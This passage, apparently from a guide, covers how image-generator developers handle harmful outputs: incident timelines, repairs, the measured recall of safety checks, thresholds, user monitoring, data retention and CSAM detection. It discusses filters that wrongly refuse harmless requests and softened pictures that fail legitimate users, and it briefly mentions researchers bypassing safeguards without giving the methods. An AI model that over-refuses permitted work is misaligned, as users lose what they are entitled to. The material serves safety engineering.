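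In *Incident response for AI*, Microsoft divides its response to harmful AI output into three stages. Staff try to reduce active harm within the first hour, extend the protection to related cases over the next 24 hours, and then repair the source, which can take much longer. The companion guidance, *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, says a company should be able to carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause.

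Most reports of a single image don't need that pace. The suggested times below start when the report arrives, but any shorter legal deadline takes priority.

| Step | Who acts | Critical | High | Moderate or low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Report team | 1 hour | 1 day | 3 days |
| Secure evidence | Report team, or authorised specialists for suspected CSAM | 1 hour | 1 day | 3 days |
| Protect the person depicted | Victim support and legal staff | Start within 1 hour | 1 day | Rarely needed |
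| Contain | Incident lead and engineers on call | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 week |
| Reproduce, where lawful | Safety testers | 1 day | 3 days | 2 weeks |
| Find the cause | Model and product engineers | 3 days | 1 week | 1 month |
| Repair | The same engineers | 2 weeks | 1 month | Next planned update |
| Test the repair | Testers who did not build it | Before release, then weekly for a month | The same | Before release, then once after a month |
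| Tell the reporter | Report team | Within a day of containment and of repair | Within 3 days of each | Within a week of repair |
| Publish | Safety lead and lawyers | Within 90 days | Within 90 days | In a regular summary |

One person, the incident lead, should have authority over the whole case. Microsoft notes that the lead doesn't have to be the strongest technical expert, and that raising a false alarm usually does much less harm than raising a real one late.

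#### Acknowledging the report and securing the evidence

An automatic receipt with a case number is useful, but a person should also write a reply that suits the sender. Staff should tell a user who received gore by accident that they aren't under suspicion and don't need to repeat the request. If a researcher reports a bypass, staff should ask for the method and whether the researcher has published it or plans to. The subject of a fake nude usually can't supply the prompt, so the report form shouldn't require one.

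*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that a useful report gives the model, its version, the product it was used through and the user's location. Most of the systems recorded only the model's name. Only two recorded whether the reporter had gone public, though the organisations that receive reports considered this critical for setting priorities.

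Few of the systems gave any guidance on CSAM. FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, starts with a question about it and refers users to the proper authorities if they answer yes. A developer's own form should likewise block uploads of suspected CSAM but still accept a report without the image.

Staff then copy the conversation, uploads, rewritten prompt, model versions and scores from the automatic checks before any of them disappear. If the harmful image was an accident, the rewritten prompt and search results matter most. If a user deliberately elicited it, the refused attempts are just as important. If a third party planted an instruction on a web page, staff need a copy of the page, because its owner can change it within minutes.

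Some companies' policies make evidence easier to lose. Mistral AI's help page, *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, says that reporting content gives the company the right to view the user's request and the model's output. It also requires users, where applicable, to delete such content from the service. A developer with that rule should save its copy as soon as the report arrives. More broadly, Microsoft warns that products that keep few logs to protect privacy leave investigators with less to examine. A company has to decide before an incident how to balance privacy against the need for evidence.

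#### Protecting the person depicted

This step depends on who is in the picture, regardless of whether the maker used a bypass or typed an open request. Staff remove copies from any gallery or shared link the company controls and stop the system from editing the same source photograph again. They can also give the person pictured written confirmation that the image is AI-generated, which may help with a school, an employer or the police.

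The company can't retrieve copies from other services, but it can explain how to request their removal. It shouldn't make the person describe the image repeatedly to different departments. If a user generated the image by accident, they may hold the only copy and may be willing to delete it, but staff must get legal advice before asking anyone to delete possible evidence of a crime.

#### Containing the harm

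Microsoft recommends containing the harm first, while the investigation continues in parallel. At 1,000 images a week, the poster phrase produces about 143 more images of severed hands for each day that containment is delayed.

For an accident, the quickest measure may be to check finished pictures from the phrase that triggered it more strictly, without sending a warning to the users, who have done nothing wrong. For a plain prohibited request, engineers can switch on a refusal. For a deliberate elicitation, they may need to temporarily block the known method and close variants, and limit rapid attempts. If the harm comes from intended use, the product is working as designed, so the incident lead needs the authority to switch the feature off.

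#### Reproducing the image and finding the cause

If the law allows it, testers run a replay test. For an accident, they repeat the reported request, and for an elicitation, they repeat the whole exchange. They test a harmful feature with consenting colleagues.

What the engineers investigate also depends on the origin. After an accident, they look for what added the harmful element. After an elicitation or a plain prohibited request, they look at each check that should have stopped the image. A check that never ran needs a different repair from one that examined the image and scored it too low. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without identifying one defect as the cause, so the developer should start some repairs before it has a complete explanation.

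Testers may have to look at hundreds of disturbing pictures. Microsoft recommends rotating staff, scheduling breaks and arranging support from colleagues, but acknowledges that rotation leaves fewer people available at any time. A team that plans for one tester when it needs three will probably miss the deadlines in the table or harm the tester.

#### Comparing the repairs

This table also uses the poster phrase to compare four repairs. Of the phrase's 200,000 weekly uses, 1,000 produce a harmful image and 199,000 do not. The performance figures are invented for illustration.

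| Repair | Typical time | Weekly effect on the poster phrase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the phrase | Hours | Stops 1,000 harmful images and refuses 199,000 harmless ones | Other wordings still work |
| Retrain the check on finished pictures (90% recall, 1% false positives) | Days to weeks | Stops 900 harmful images and wrongly blocks 1,990 harmless ones | The generator still makes the images |
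| Retrain the generator (harmful rate falls to 0.05%) | Weeks to months | Leaves 100 harmful images and blocks nothing | May change other pictures for the worse |
| Withdraw the feature | Hours | Stops all 200,000 pictures | Removes every legitimate use too |

Blocking the phrase would refuse 199 people for every harmful picture it stopped. Blocking makes more sense when almost everyone who types a phrase wants something forbidden, as with a bypass that has no innocent use. Even then, Microsoft's incident guidance describes block lists as necessary for emergencies but "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because people adapt their wording. Microsoft had already run into this with Copilot Designer in 2024, when it had to block a misspelling as well as the original phrase.

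A retrained check can recognise the severed hand whatever words produced it, and engineers can release the new check without changing the generator. But someone who can make many attempts may find a picture that the check misses. Retraining the generator reduces the number of harmful pictures that reach the check. With both repairs, 100 harmful images a week would reach the check, and about 10 would get past it if it still caught 90% of the remaining images. Using both repairs is usually best for accidents and for bypasses that keep returning in new forms.

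If people have already downloaded an open model, retraining protects only those who install the new version. The developer can warn the others but can't force them to update.

Withdrawing the poster feature would be unreasonable, but withdrawing a button for editing strangers' photographs may be the only adequate fix, because no check can establish whether the stranger agreed.

#### Testing variants and harmless neighbours

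Someone other than the engineer who built the repair should test it against two sets of requests. The first set contains variants, which are other ways of reaching the harmful image, including misspellings, translations and different subjects. The second contains harmless neighbours, which resemble the reported request but should still work, such as requests for posters about gloves, first aid or saw guards. For a bypass, the set of variants should be much larger, because determined users will look for wording that the repair misses. For an accident, testers need more harmless neighbours, because most people who use similar words want an ordinary picture.

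A new check might stop all 1,000 harmful images but also block 2% of 500,000 harmless workshop pictures, refusing 10,000 people a week who may never complain. In the forum thread *Just trying to help report errors*, a developer using OpenAI's image model wrote that the safety system had rejected their third request. The error message sent them to a help page where they couldn't find a form for reporting the mistake, and another user said they would have to use the support chat. One thread can't show how common this is, but a company that makes such reports difficult will underestimate the damage its fixes do.

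A clean test before release isn't enough either. If 3,000 runs of the poster phrase produce no harmful images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 200 images a week. Microsoft therefore recommends a watch period after each stage, with continued monitoring under varied conditions. Staff should decide in advance what would end that period and what would reopen the case.

#### Telling the reporter

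OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it will tell people who file reports, "as appropriate", whether their report led to enforcement action. That may be enough for someone who reported another user's account. It doesn't help a user who reported a harmful image generated by accident, because there is no one to punish and the user mainly needs to know whether the generator still produces the image.

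A useful reply gives the case number, the company's finding, what it has changed and any part of the problem that remains. A person shown in an image also needs to know which copies the company removed. A researcher needs to know whether the method they reported still works and when they can discuss it publicly. If staff decided to take no action, they should give the reason and explain how to appeal.

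#### Publishing what others need

A flaw in one company's generator may also exist in another's, as Mindgard found when its altered prompt worked on Grok too. If OpenAI had shared Mindgard's report with SpaceXAI, SpaceXAI could have tested Grok before Mindgard did. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports, so the researcher usually has to contact each company separately.

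FLARE-AI can prepare one report for many recipients. When it launched in July, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). It can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, whose staff have long helped companies coordinate fixes for software flaws. They can review a report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers.

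Who needs to know what depends on how the harmful images arose. After an accident, the developer can publish the kind of request affected, the dates, the estimated number of images and the fix, so that users can recognise what happened to them. After someone bypasses the safeguards, the developer should share the method privately with other developers and publish only the effect and the fix. If a feature was itself harmful, users need to know what the product no longer does and how people shown in earlier images can get help.

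Confidentiality agreements can prevent researchers from publishing their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic require secrecy from participants in their private bounties, and that Anthropic's rules apply even to flaws it has fixed. They propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. OpenAI's 2024 security rules set a target of 90 days for authorising publication, and the same limit would suit most image reports. If the repair isn't ready by then, the developer can disclose that the problem exists but withhold the wording that triggers it.

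## How much do automatic checks on prompts and images catch?

A report usually reaches the developer because a harmful image got past the automatic checks, so reports alone can't show how well the checks work. The developer also has to test the checks and count what they stop and what they miss. OpenAI publishes some of these counts. In its September 2026 test of Images 2.5, about one in ninety prompts written to provoke a violation produced an unsafe picture that would have reached the user.

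### What each check can stop

OpenAI runs four live checks in Images 2.5. Each one has different information to work with, so each stops different cases.

The first check screens the request and can refuse it before the model generates an image. It works best on plain prohibited requests, because the user states openly what they want. It also stops deliberate elicitation when the request is poorly disguised. It is almost useless against accidents, because a harmless request, such as one for a workshop safety poster, contains nothing to refuse.

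The second check examines an uploaded photo by itself. It can stop someone from extending or altering a picture that is already explicit or gory. It can also make the later checks stricter. For example, if Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, detects a possible minor in an upload, it applies tighter limits to everything the user makes from that upload, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). An ordinary holiday photo correctly passes this check.

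The third check analyses the photo and the instruction together, because each can be harmless on its own. Adding blood to a shirt is fine in a drawing of a vampire but may be a threat in a photograph of a local councillor. This check is the main defence against abusive edits of ordinary photos, whether the user asks openly or disguises the request. It can't establish whether the person in the photo consented.

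The fourth check inspects the finished picture, so it can catch a harmful element wherever it came from. It is the only check that can stop an accident caused by the generator itself, such as when the generator adds a corpse to a butcher's window and neither the prompt nor the upload contained one. If the chat model adds a harmful detail while rewriting the prompt, OpenAI's monitor can catch it earlier, because it checks all the text that goes to the generator. The fourth check also helps against deliberate elicitation, since a disguised prompt still has to produce a visibly prohibited picture.

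None of the four checks prevents harm from intended use. If the developer's rules allow users to make pictures of strangers in bikinis, a check that enforces those rules perfectly will let every such picture through.

### Why two checks are better than one

Several checks protect users better than one only if they miss different things. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 gives enough detail to test this. An automated grader reviewed 3,112 images made with prompts meant to provoke violations, judging each image ten times and taking the consensus. It found that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of those each check would have caught.

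The check on finished pictures caught 598 of the images (87.3%), and the check on prompts caught 529 (77.2%). The picture check caught 129 that the prompt check missed, the prompt check caught 60 that the picture check missed, and both missed 27. Adding the prompt check to the picture check therefore cut the number of missed images from 87 to 27.

If the two checks missed images independently, about 20 of the violating images (12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9%) would get past both. In fact 27 did, which suggests that an image that gets past one check is somewhat more likely to get past the other, but the overlap is small.

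The combined recall of 96.1% overstates the protection against accidents, where an innocent prompt produces a harmful image. It includes the prompt check, which did well in this test because the testers wrote the prompts to provoke violations. When the prompt is innocent, almost all the protection comes from the picture check. If its recall were the same for accidents as in this test, about one in eight of these images would reach the user. OpenAI did not measure accidents separately, so the true share could be higher or lower.

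#### Why recall can mislead

Almost the same share of all attempts on Images 2.0 ended with an undetected violation in thinking mode (58 of 6,944, or 0.84%) as in standard mode (27 of 3,112, or 0.87%). However, the checks in thinking mode caught only 87.5% of violating images, so they missed more than three times the share that they missed in standard mode.

This is because thinking mode made far fewer violating images to begin with: 6.7% of its output, compared with 22.0% for the other mode. OpenAI trained it to turn a prohibited request into a safe picture where it can. The remaining violations may be subtler and therefore harder to detect. A developer that judged the two modes by recall alone would wrongly conclude that thinking mode was more dangerous.

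All of these figures depend on the grader. If it misses a violating image, the image counts as safe, and the checks look better than they are. The risk is greatest if the grader and the checks miss the same kinds of images. The grader does have more time than a live check, so it can judge an image ten times. A live check has to finish while the user waits, and OpenAI says the fastest version of Images 2.6 can make a low-quality picture in six seconds.

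### The Images 2.5 results

OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 as the baseline. It again used prompts written to provoke violations, and classified each result as a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that the checks would have let through. These are the main results for Sunburst. The last column gives the unsafe pictures as a share of blocks and unsafe pictures combined.

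| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Shown by Images 2.0 | Shown, as a share of outcomes that were not safe pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% | 4.7% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 3.8% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% | 4.8% |
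| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% | 0% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% | 21.9% |

Flare showed unsafe pictures for 1.41% of all prompts and for 1.93% of violent ones, the same as Images 2.0.

#### What the last column means

The checks stopped about 170 sexual prompts for every one that produced an unsafe picture. The ratio was about 25 to one for violence and less than four to one for wrongdoing (requests for images that help with crimes and similar acts). So the checks seem to recognise nudity far more reliably than pictures that would help someone commit a crime. This makes sense, because recognising a dangerous diagram requires working out what it teaches, while nudity is directly visible.

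The checks may have missed more than 4.7% of unsafe pictures, because OpenAI counts any test prompt that the checks stopped as a block, and some of those prompts might have produced harmless pictures. If that were true of a third of the blocks, the share of unsafe pictures missed would be about 6.9%. The 4.7% also can't be compared with the 3.9% missed in the earlier test of Images 2.0, because that test counted only pictures that the grader had judged to be violations.

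The table also shows that sexual content depends most on blocking. Nearly nine in ten sexual prompts ended in a block, whereas hate prompts produced a safe picture nearly nine times in ten. If a fault switched the checks off, sexual prompts would probably let the most harm through.

#### How firm the improvement is

The share of pictures shown that were unsafe fell by about a third, from 1.64% to 1.09%, but no difference in this share was statistically significant, overall or in any category.

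The percentages appear to be based on few unsafe images. The overall results fit 34 unsafe images from Sunburst and 51 from Images 2.0 on a set of 3,112 prompts, the number OpenAI used in April. The results for sexual content fit one unsafe image from Sunburst and four from Images 2.0 on 193 prompts. The results for extremism fit none from Sunburst and one from Images 2.0 on only 39 prompts. Even with no unsafe images from 39 prompts, Sunburst's true rate could be as high as about 7%.

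The improvement may still be real, but a test would need roughly 7,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall this size. Sunburst did produce significantly more safe pictures than Images 2.0 and had significantly fewer prompts blocked.

Results from different system cards are even harder to compare. Unsafe pictures from Images 2.0 got past the checks in 0.87% of attempts in April and 1.64% in September. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grading or the checks in between, so it is safer to compare only models that went through the same test.

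OpenAI also warns that the findings apply only to a fixed set of prompts and the safeguards it tested, and outsiders keep inventing new prompts. Mindgard made small changes to a joke to create the restoration prompt that produced the violent ChatGPT pictures reported in June 2026. A test written before the joke existed probably would not have included that prompt. The product has also changed since September. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, which the company released in November.

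### Rare failures at 4 billion images a week

OpenAI states in the card that the figures don't represent ordinary traffic. Most people ask for things like birthday cards and product photos, so applying the 1.09% rate to OpenAI's 4 billion images a week would give an unrealistically high estimate of almost 44 million unsafe pictures a week.

A better calculation requires the share of ordinary prompts that resemble the test prompts, which OpenAI has not published in its system cards. If that share were one in 100,000, to pick a number for illustration, there would be 40,000 such prompts a week, and 1.09% of them, or 436, would produce unsafe images. The overall failure rate would then be about one in ten million images, not counting accidents.

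A rate of exactly one in ten million would mean 400 unsafe pictures a week, or nearly 21,000 a year. That rate would be good by most engineering standards, but any of those pictures could be a fake nude of someone's classmate.

No practical test can confirm a rate that low, because it would take about 30 million clean runs. Checking delivered pictures at random is no better, since a sample of a million would contain only 0.1 unsafe pictures on average. Reviewers will find more unsafe pictures by checking those that scored just below the blocking threshold, but they can't estimate the overall rate from that sample without correcting for how they chose it.

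#### What an average hides

The number of failures doesn't show how they are distributed among users. Four hundred unsafe images might include one accidental result for each of 400 people, or one man might have made all 400 of his former girlfriend. Both cases require a repair to the generator, and the second also requires action against the account.

The 1.09% has the same limitation. Because there is only one result per prompt, it could mean that 34 of the prompts work every time, or that all 3,112 work about once in 92 attempts. In the first case, blocking 34 methods would solve the problem until people found more. In the second, anyone who tried any of the prompts enough times would eventually succeed.

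The significance test compares only the prompts on which one model failed and the other didn't. The difference between 34 and 51 failures was not significant, but it would have been if the models had failed on more than about nine of the same prompts. Most of Sunburst's failures were therefore on prompts that Images 2.0 handled safely in the same test. This could be due to chance or to differences between the models. Running each prompt a hundred times on each model would show which.

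### Google and other developers

*A Safety Report*, an independent study, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on T2ISafety, a set of prompts for testing image generators. Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream 40%. Both did badly on violence and disturbing content.

The two companies' products were tested with different prompts, graders and definitions of a safe result, and OpenAI wrote its own test and graded its own product. The results therefore don't show that Google's product is about 50 times as dangerous as OpenAI's. A fair ranking would need to test every company's product as ordinary customers receive it, using the same prompts and the same grader.

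The comparison between Google's Nano Banana Pro and Seedream is more informative because both were given the same test. Nano Banana Pro tends to soften the request and draw a safer picture. Seedream tends either to block the request or to let it through, and when its filters fail, the picture is often extreme. The two safe rates don't capture this difference in how bad the failures are. OpenAI's results suggest that its system uses both approaches, mostly drawing safer pictures for hateful requests and mostly blocking sexual ones.

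Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes safeguards from an earlier stage. The company, which makes video and image generators, says it uses hash matching, classifiers and language models to keep sexual content involving children or adults out of its training data. It says it also tests models before release, as far as the law permits. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders can't tell from a description how often they fail.

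### Wrongly blocked requests

A developer could eliminate unsafe images by refusing every request, so anyone reporting how much harm a check prevents also needs to report how many harmless requests it refuses.

In October 2023, after people used Bing Image Creator to make offensive pictures, Microsoft tightened its filters, and users complained that the tool had begun refusing harmless prompts. Microsoft's later block on "pro choice" in Copilot Designer had a similar effect. Complaints show that filters block harmless prompts, but not how often, because most people who get an unexplained refusal change the prompt or give up.

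The Images 2.5 card includes no test on harmless prompts. OpenAI did publish figures on harmless material for Sora 2, its video model, in September 2025. Its testers ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and graded the results. They then measured how much of the unsafe material the production checks blocked and how much of the harmless material the checks allowed. Subtracting the second figure from 100% gives the share of harmless material wrongly blocked.

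| Category | Unsafe material blocked | Harmless material wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Sexual content using a person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |
| Sexual content without a likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |

An ordinary user probably faces a much lower risk of a wrongful block than these figures suggest. The harmless material came from adversarial prompts, so much of it probably resembled something forbidden. The figures also describe a video model that is now more than a year old. They are still useful, because the surgeon, the historian and the horror director also make requests that resemble forbidden ones.

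#### How a threshold sets the balance

A lower blocking threshold catches more harmful pictures but also blocks more harmless ones. The self-harm figures are consistent with a low threshold, since they show the highest share of unsafe material caught and of harmless material blocked.

A threshold can't explain every difference, though. The checks did better on both measures for sexual content that used someone's likeness than for sexual content that didn't. Moving a threshold improves one measure at the expense of the other, so in this test the checks must have been better at telling harmful from harmless when a likeness was involved. Better training can help a check tell them apart, and so can more information, such as the conversation that led to the request.

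Each further tightening of the checks usually has greater drawbacks than the last. Suppose a generator makes 4 billion pictures a week and 40,000 of them contain gore nobody asked for. The performance figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Recall | Harmless pictures blocked | Gory pictures shown | Harmless pictures blocked each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.001% | 8,000 | 40,000 |
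| Middle | 95% | 0.01% | 2,000 | 400,000 |
| Strict | 99% | 0.1% | 400 | 4,000,000 |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one stops 6,000 more gory pictures and blocks 360,000 more harmless ones, or 60 for each gory picture stopped. Moving from middle to strict stops only 1,600 more gory pictures and blocks another 3.6 million harmless ones, or 2,250 for each. A developer might choose the middle setting for gore, but it should probably choose the strict one for sexual images of children.

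The same reasoning gives a rule for a single picture. Let *h* be the number of times worse it is to show a harmful picture than to block a harmless one, and let *p* be the probability that the picture is harmful. Blocking is better when *p* × *h* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* > 1/(1 + *h*). If *h* is 60, the developer should block any picture with more than about a 1.6% chance of being harmful. If *h* is 2,250, the threshold is about 0.04%.

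The value of *h* can't be calculated, because it is a judgement about how bad each outcome is. The rule also works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. If only one in a thousand pictures scored at 2% turns out to be harmful, the developer will block far more pictures than it intended.

A service can set different thresholds for different users and uses. In Sora 2, OpenAI applied stricter limits to users who might be under 18 and to videos in its public feed. Both choices follow from the rule, because a gory video does more harm when the viewer is a child or when thousands of people see it. An adult making a private storyboard could reasonably get a more lenient setting.

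#### Softened pictures

Generating a safer picture can avoid some of this trade-off. A user who asks for a battlefield and gets one without severed limbs may be happy with it, and the developer has neither shown gore nor refused the request.

But softening can also fail people without appearing in the figures for wrongful blocking. If a nurse asks for a picture of an infected wound and gets a faint pink scratch, she doesn't have what she needs, but a test would count the picture as safe. If the product doesn't notify her that it changed the request, she may think the generator can't draw wounds, or may print a misleading picture in a leaflet. Developers should therefore test whether permitted requests produce accurate pictures, as well as whether they produce any picture.

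#### Thresholds for outside apps

Companies that build apps on someone else's generator may have to set their own thresholds. For example, a medical publisher that uses OpenAI's free moderation model could allow more blood than a children's drawing app.

However, the model scores images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to OpenAI, the categories for hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors work only on text, so an app that relied on this tool alone could let through a hateful cartoon with no words in it. OpenAI (2026) has a separate classifier for child abuse images.

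OpenAI's accuracy figures for the moderation model also cover only text and date from September 2024. They are AUPRC scores, which summarise precision and recall over every threshold and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. The model scored 0.822 for graphic violence and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. An app maker can't choose an image threshold from those numbers. It needs a few thousand pictures like the ones its customers make, labelled by people who understand the subject, so it can count the errors at each threshold before launch.

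## How much monitoring of users is reasonable?

Checking images one at a time can't reveal that the same account has tried 200 times to get a particular image, or that a thousand people began pasting the same prompt that morning. To find such patterns, the developer has to keep records and review them offline. Those records contain people's faces, jokes, and details of their illnesses and sexual interests, and nearly all of those people have done nothing wrong.

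A developer should continuously monitor what its image generator produces and which requests cause problems, without identifying who made them. It should examine a particular account's activity only when it has evidence about that account's owner, and it should need less evidence when the suspected harm is more serious. The examination may lead the developer to suspend the account or report its owner.

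### Monitoring the system

The simplest method is to judge a random sample of finished pictures. When outside researchers sampled Grok's pictures on X in January 2026, they classed 65% as sexualised. A sample of just 100 would have put the share between about 55% and 74%, and xAI could have drawn one on any day without looking up any user's name. Sampling is therefore good at revealing harm from intended use, because a harmful feature causes harm often, but even a large sample will usually miss rare harms.

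Complaint rates can reveal rarer faults, but mostly those that produce harmful images by accident. Suppose a product makes 10 million pictures a day and normally receives 50 complaints a day about gore. That number would typically vary by about 7 (the square root of 50) by chance, so 80 complaints on the day after an update would suggest that the update caused the increase.

The developer can also look for prompts that suddenly become popular. Software groups similar prompts and counts the accounts that use them. The missing-photo joke would have appeared as a group that grew from almost nothing in a few days. A bypass copied from a message board would show the same growth, so staff have to read the prompts to tell whether users are getting harmful images by accident or on purpose. This check won't detect a method that one person keeps private.

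Counting accounts requires an identifier, but a temporary code that the software deletes after the count is enough. The developer can also hide any group of prompts that came from fewer than, say, 50 accounts, so that staff never read a prompt that only a few people wrote.

### Monitoring people

An account history lists one user's prompts, uploads, refusals and flagged images in chronological order. It is the best way to find deliberate attempts to elicit harmful images and repeated, undisguised requests for prohibited ones. It can also show that someone has edited the same stranger's face 40 times, even if each edit looked harmless.

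Software can compile a user's history, but a person usually has to judge intent. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that staff review possible child abuse only after a classifier flags it, and that only trained experts on the responsible teams can see the material. Microsoft uses software and staff to check prompts and images on its Foundry platform for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a customer is breaking its terms.

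The most serious step is a report to the authorities. When a user uploads or requests CSAM, OpenAI reports it to NCMEC and immediately bans the account. If there is evidence that a child is still being abused, OpenAI's staff investigate further and send NCMEC a supplementary report to prioritize.

### What developers keep, and for how long

Thirty days is a common limit on how long providers keep user data. OpenAI removes deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days and clears API requests and outputs from its logs after the same period, unless the law requires it to keep them longer. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, gave the same maximum in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft keeps prompts and generated content to detect abuse.

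A 30-day log can be too short. Mindgard told OpenAI about its first bypass 27 days after finding it, so such a log would have held the earliest attempts for only three more days. A woman may not learn for months that someone has made a fake nude of her. One compromise is to delete prompts and pictures after 30 days but keep a record for a year that links each picture's fingerprint to the account that made it. If she brings the picture to the developer within that year, staff can identify the account. The record contains no pictures for anyone to browse, but it would still reveal who made a given image, and a court could order the developer to hand it over.

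Some business customers want the developer to store nothing. OpenAI offers approved API customers zero data retention, but it still keeps images flagged as possible CSAM so that staff can review and report them. Ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including paid Plus and Pro accounts, don't qualify, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

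In August 2026 two leading companies disagreed about whether safety requires storing customer data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had imposed a 30-day retention period on business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. Anthropic's rule applies to its Claude models, not an image generator, but developers of image generators face the same choice. Sending only a signal exposes much less of the customer's data, but it also gives staff little information for checking whether the signal is wrong. Microsoft tells customers who opt out of human review that its abuse detection may become less accurate.

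### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose one image in 100,000 is abusive, and a classifier catches 90% of abusive images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 100 million images, 1,000 are abusive, and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags 99,999 of the 99,999,000 harmless images. Its precision is therefore 900 ÷ 100,899, or roughly 0.9%, which means about 111 wrong flags for each correct one.

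The precision, or the share of flags that are correct, is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of images that are abusive, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate. Perfect recall would raise the precision here only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless image in 111,000.

Automatically banning accounts after one flag would therefore be indefensible. If each flag were on a different account, the developer would ban about 100,000 innocent people to stop 900 abusers.

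Sending every flag to a person doesn't work well either. At 30 seconds a picture, reviewers would need about 840 hours to check the flagged pictures from every 100 million images. At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, that comes to about 33,600 hours, or more than 1,300 people each reviewing for 25 hours a week. Reviewers who see 111 harmless pictures for every abusive one may also start dismissing flags too quickly.

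The developer has to narrow down the flagged images before people review them. One way is to add a second check that uses different information, such as the conversation. If it keeps 90% of the abusive images and only 1% of the harmless ones, 810 abusive images and about 1,000 harmless ones remain. Precision rises to about 45%, and one person can review them all in 15 hours, but the second check misses another 90 abusive images. This calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two classifiers trained on similar pictures may well both flag the same family photo of a child in the bath.

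Another way is to wait for repeated flags. Suppose 2 million accounts made those 100 million images, 50 each, and 200 of the accounts made five abusive images apiece.

| Flags needed | Innocent accounts selected | Abusive accounts selected | Share of selected accounts that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 97,600 | 200 | 0.2% |
| 2 | About 2,370 | 200 | 7.8% |
| 3 | About 38 | 198 | 84% |

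The improvement is large, but real false positives don't occur at random. A mother who edits an album of baby pictures could set off the classifier a dozen times for the same innocent reason. Three flags should therefore prompt a human review, and the reviewer should decide whether to ban the user. The method also misses a man who makes one fake nude of a colleague and stops. For the most serious harms, one strong flag has to be enough to prompt a human review.

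### Hash matching

A match with a known abuse image is much better evidence than a classifier's score. Hash matching finds these images by comparing short codes that describe each picture's visual pattern. Perceptual hashes are useful here because they change very little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so the software looks for nearly identical codes as well as identical ones.

A company needs both matching technology and a list of codes from confirmed abuse images, and OpenAI points out that not every supplier provides both. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is one matching technology, and NCMEC supplies several lists, including one of AI-generated material. Hive's *CSAM Detection* documentation describes the usual order, in which the service looks for a match first and runs a classifier only if it finds none. OpenAI matches files against material that its child safety team has flagged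 and against a library vetted by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection tools.

A match between an upload and a list of known abuse images shows that the user had a copy of one, which a fault in the generator can't explain. It doesn't prove that the user knew what the file was, and the lists can contain mistakes, so a trained person should still confirm the match.

The method can catch later copies of a generated picture once investigators have added it to a list. Existing photographs also matter to AI companies. Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) notes that AI-generated material is still a small share of all CSAM, and OpenAI has found users uploading abuse images to ChatGPT.

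### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for new child sexual abuse images, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier is free to organisations that OpenAI approves. It gives a separate signal if an image may be AI-generated, and according to Newsroom America, OpenAI described it as the first widely available tool to do so. The signal can help investigators decide whether there is a real child to look for, though an AI-altered image may also show a real child.

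NCMEC helped design, train and evaluate the classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that this partnership let OpenAI use tightly controlled data from past cases. OpenAI's model card, published the same day, also covers internal signals for severe subcategories of abuse.

Cutting flags by 48% while catching about the same amount of abuse, as OpenAI estimated, would help a great deal in the example above. Staff would have about 48,000 fewer innocent pictures to open, and 900 of the remaining 52,500 or so flags would be correct. Precision would still be only 1.7%, or 57 wrong flags for each correct one. OpenAI made the estimate on pictures that users had uploaded, so the reduction for generated pictures may be larger or smaller.

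#### What the partners found

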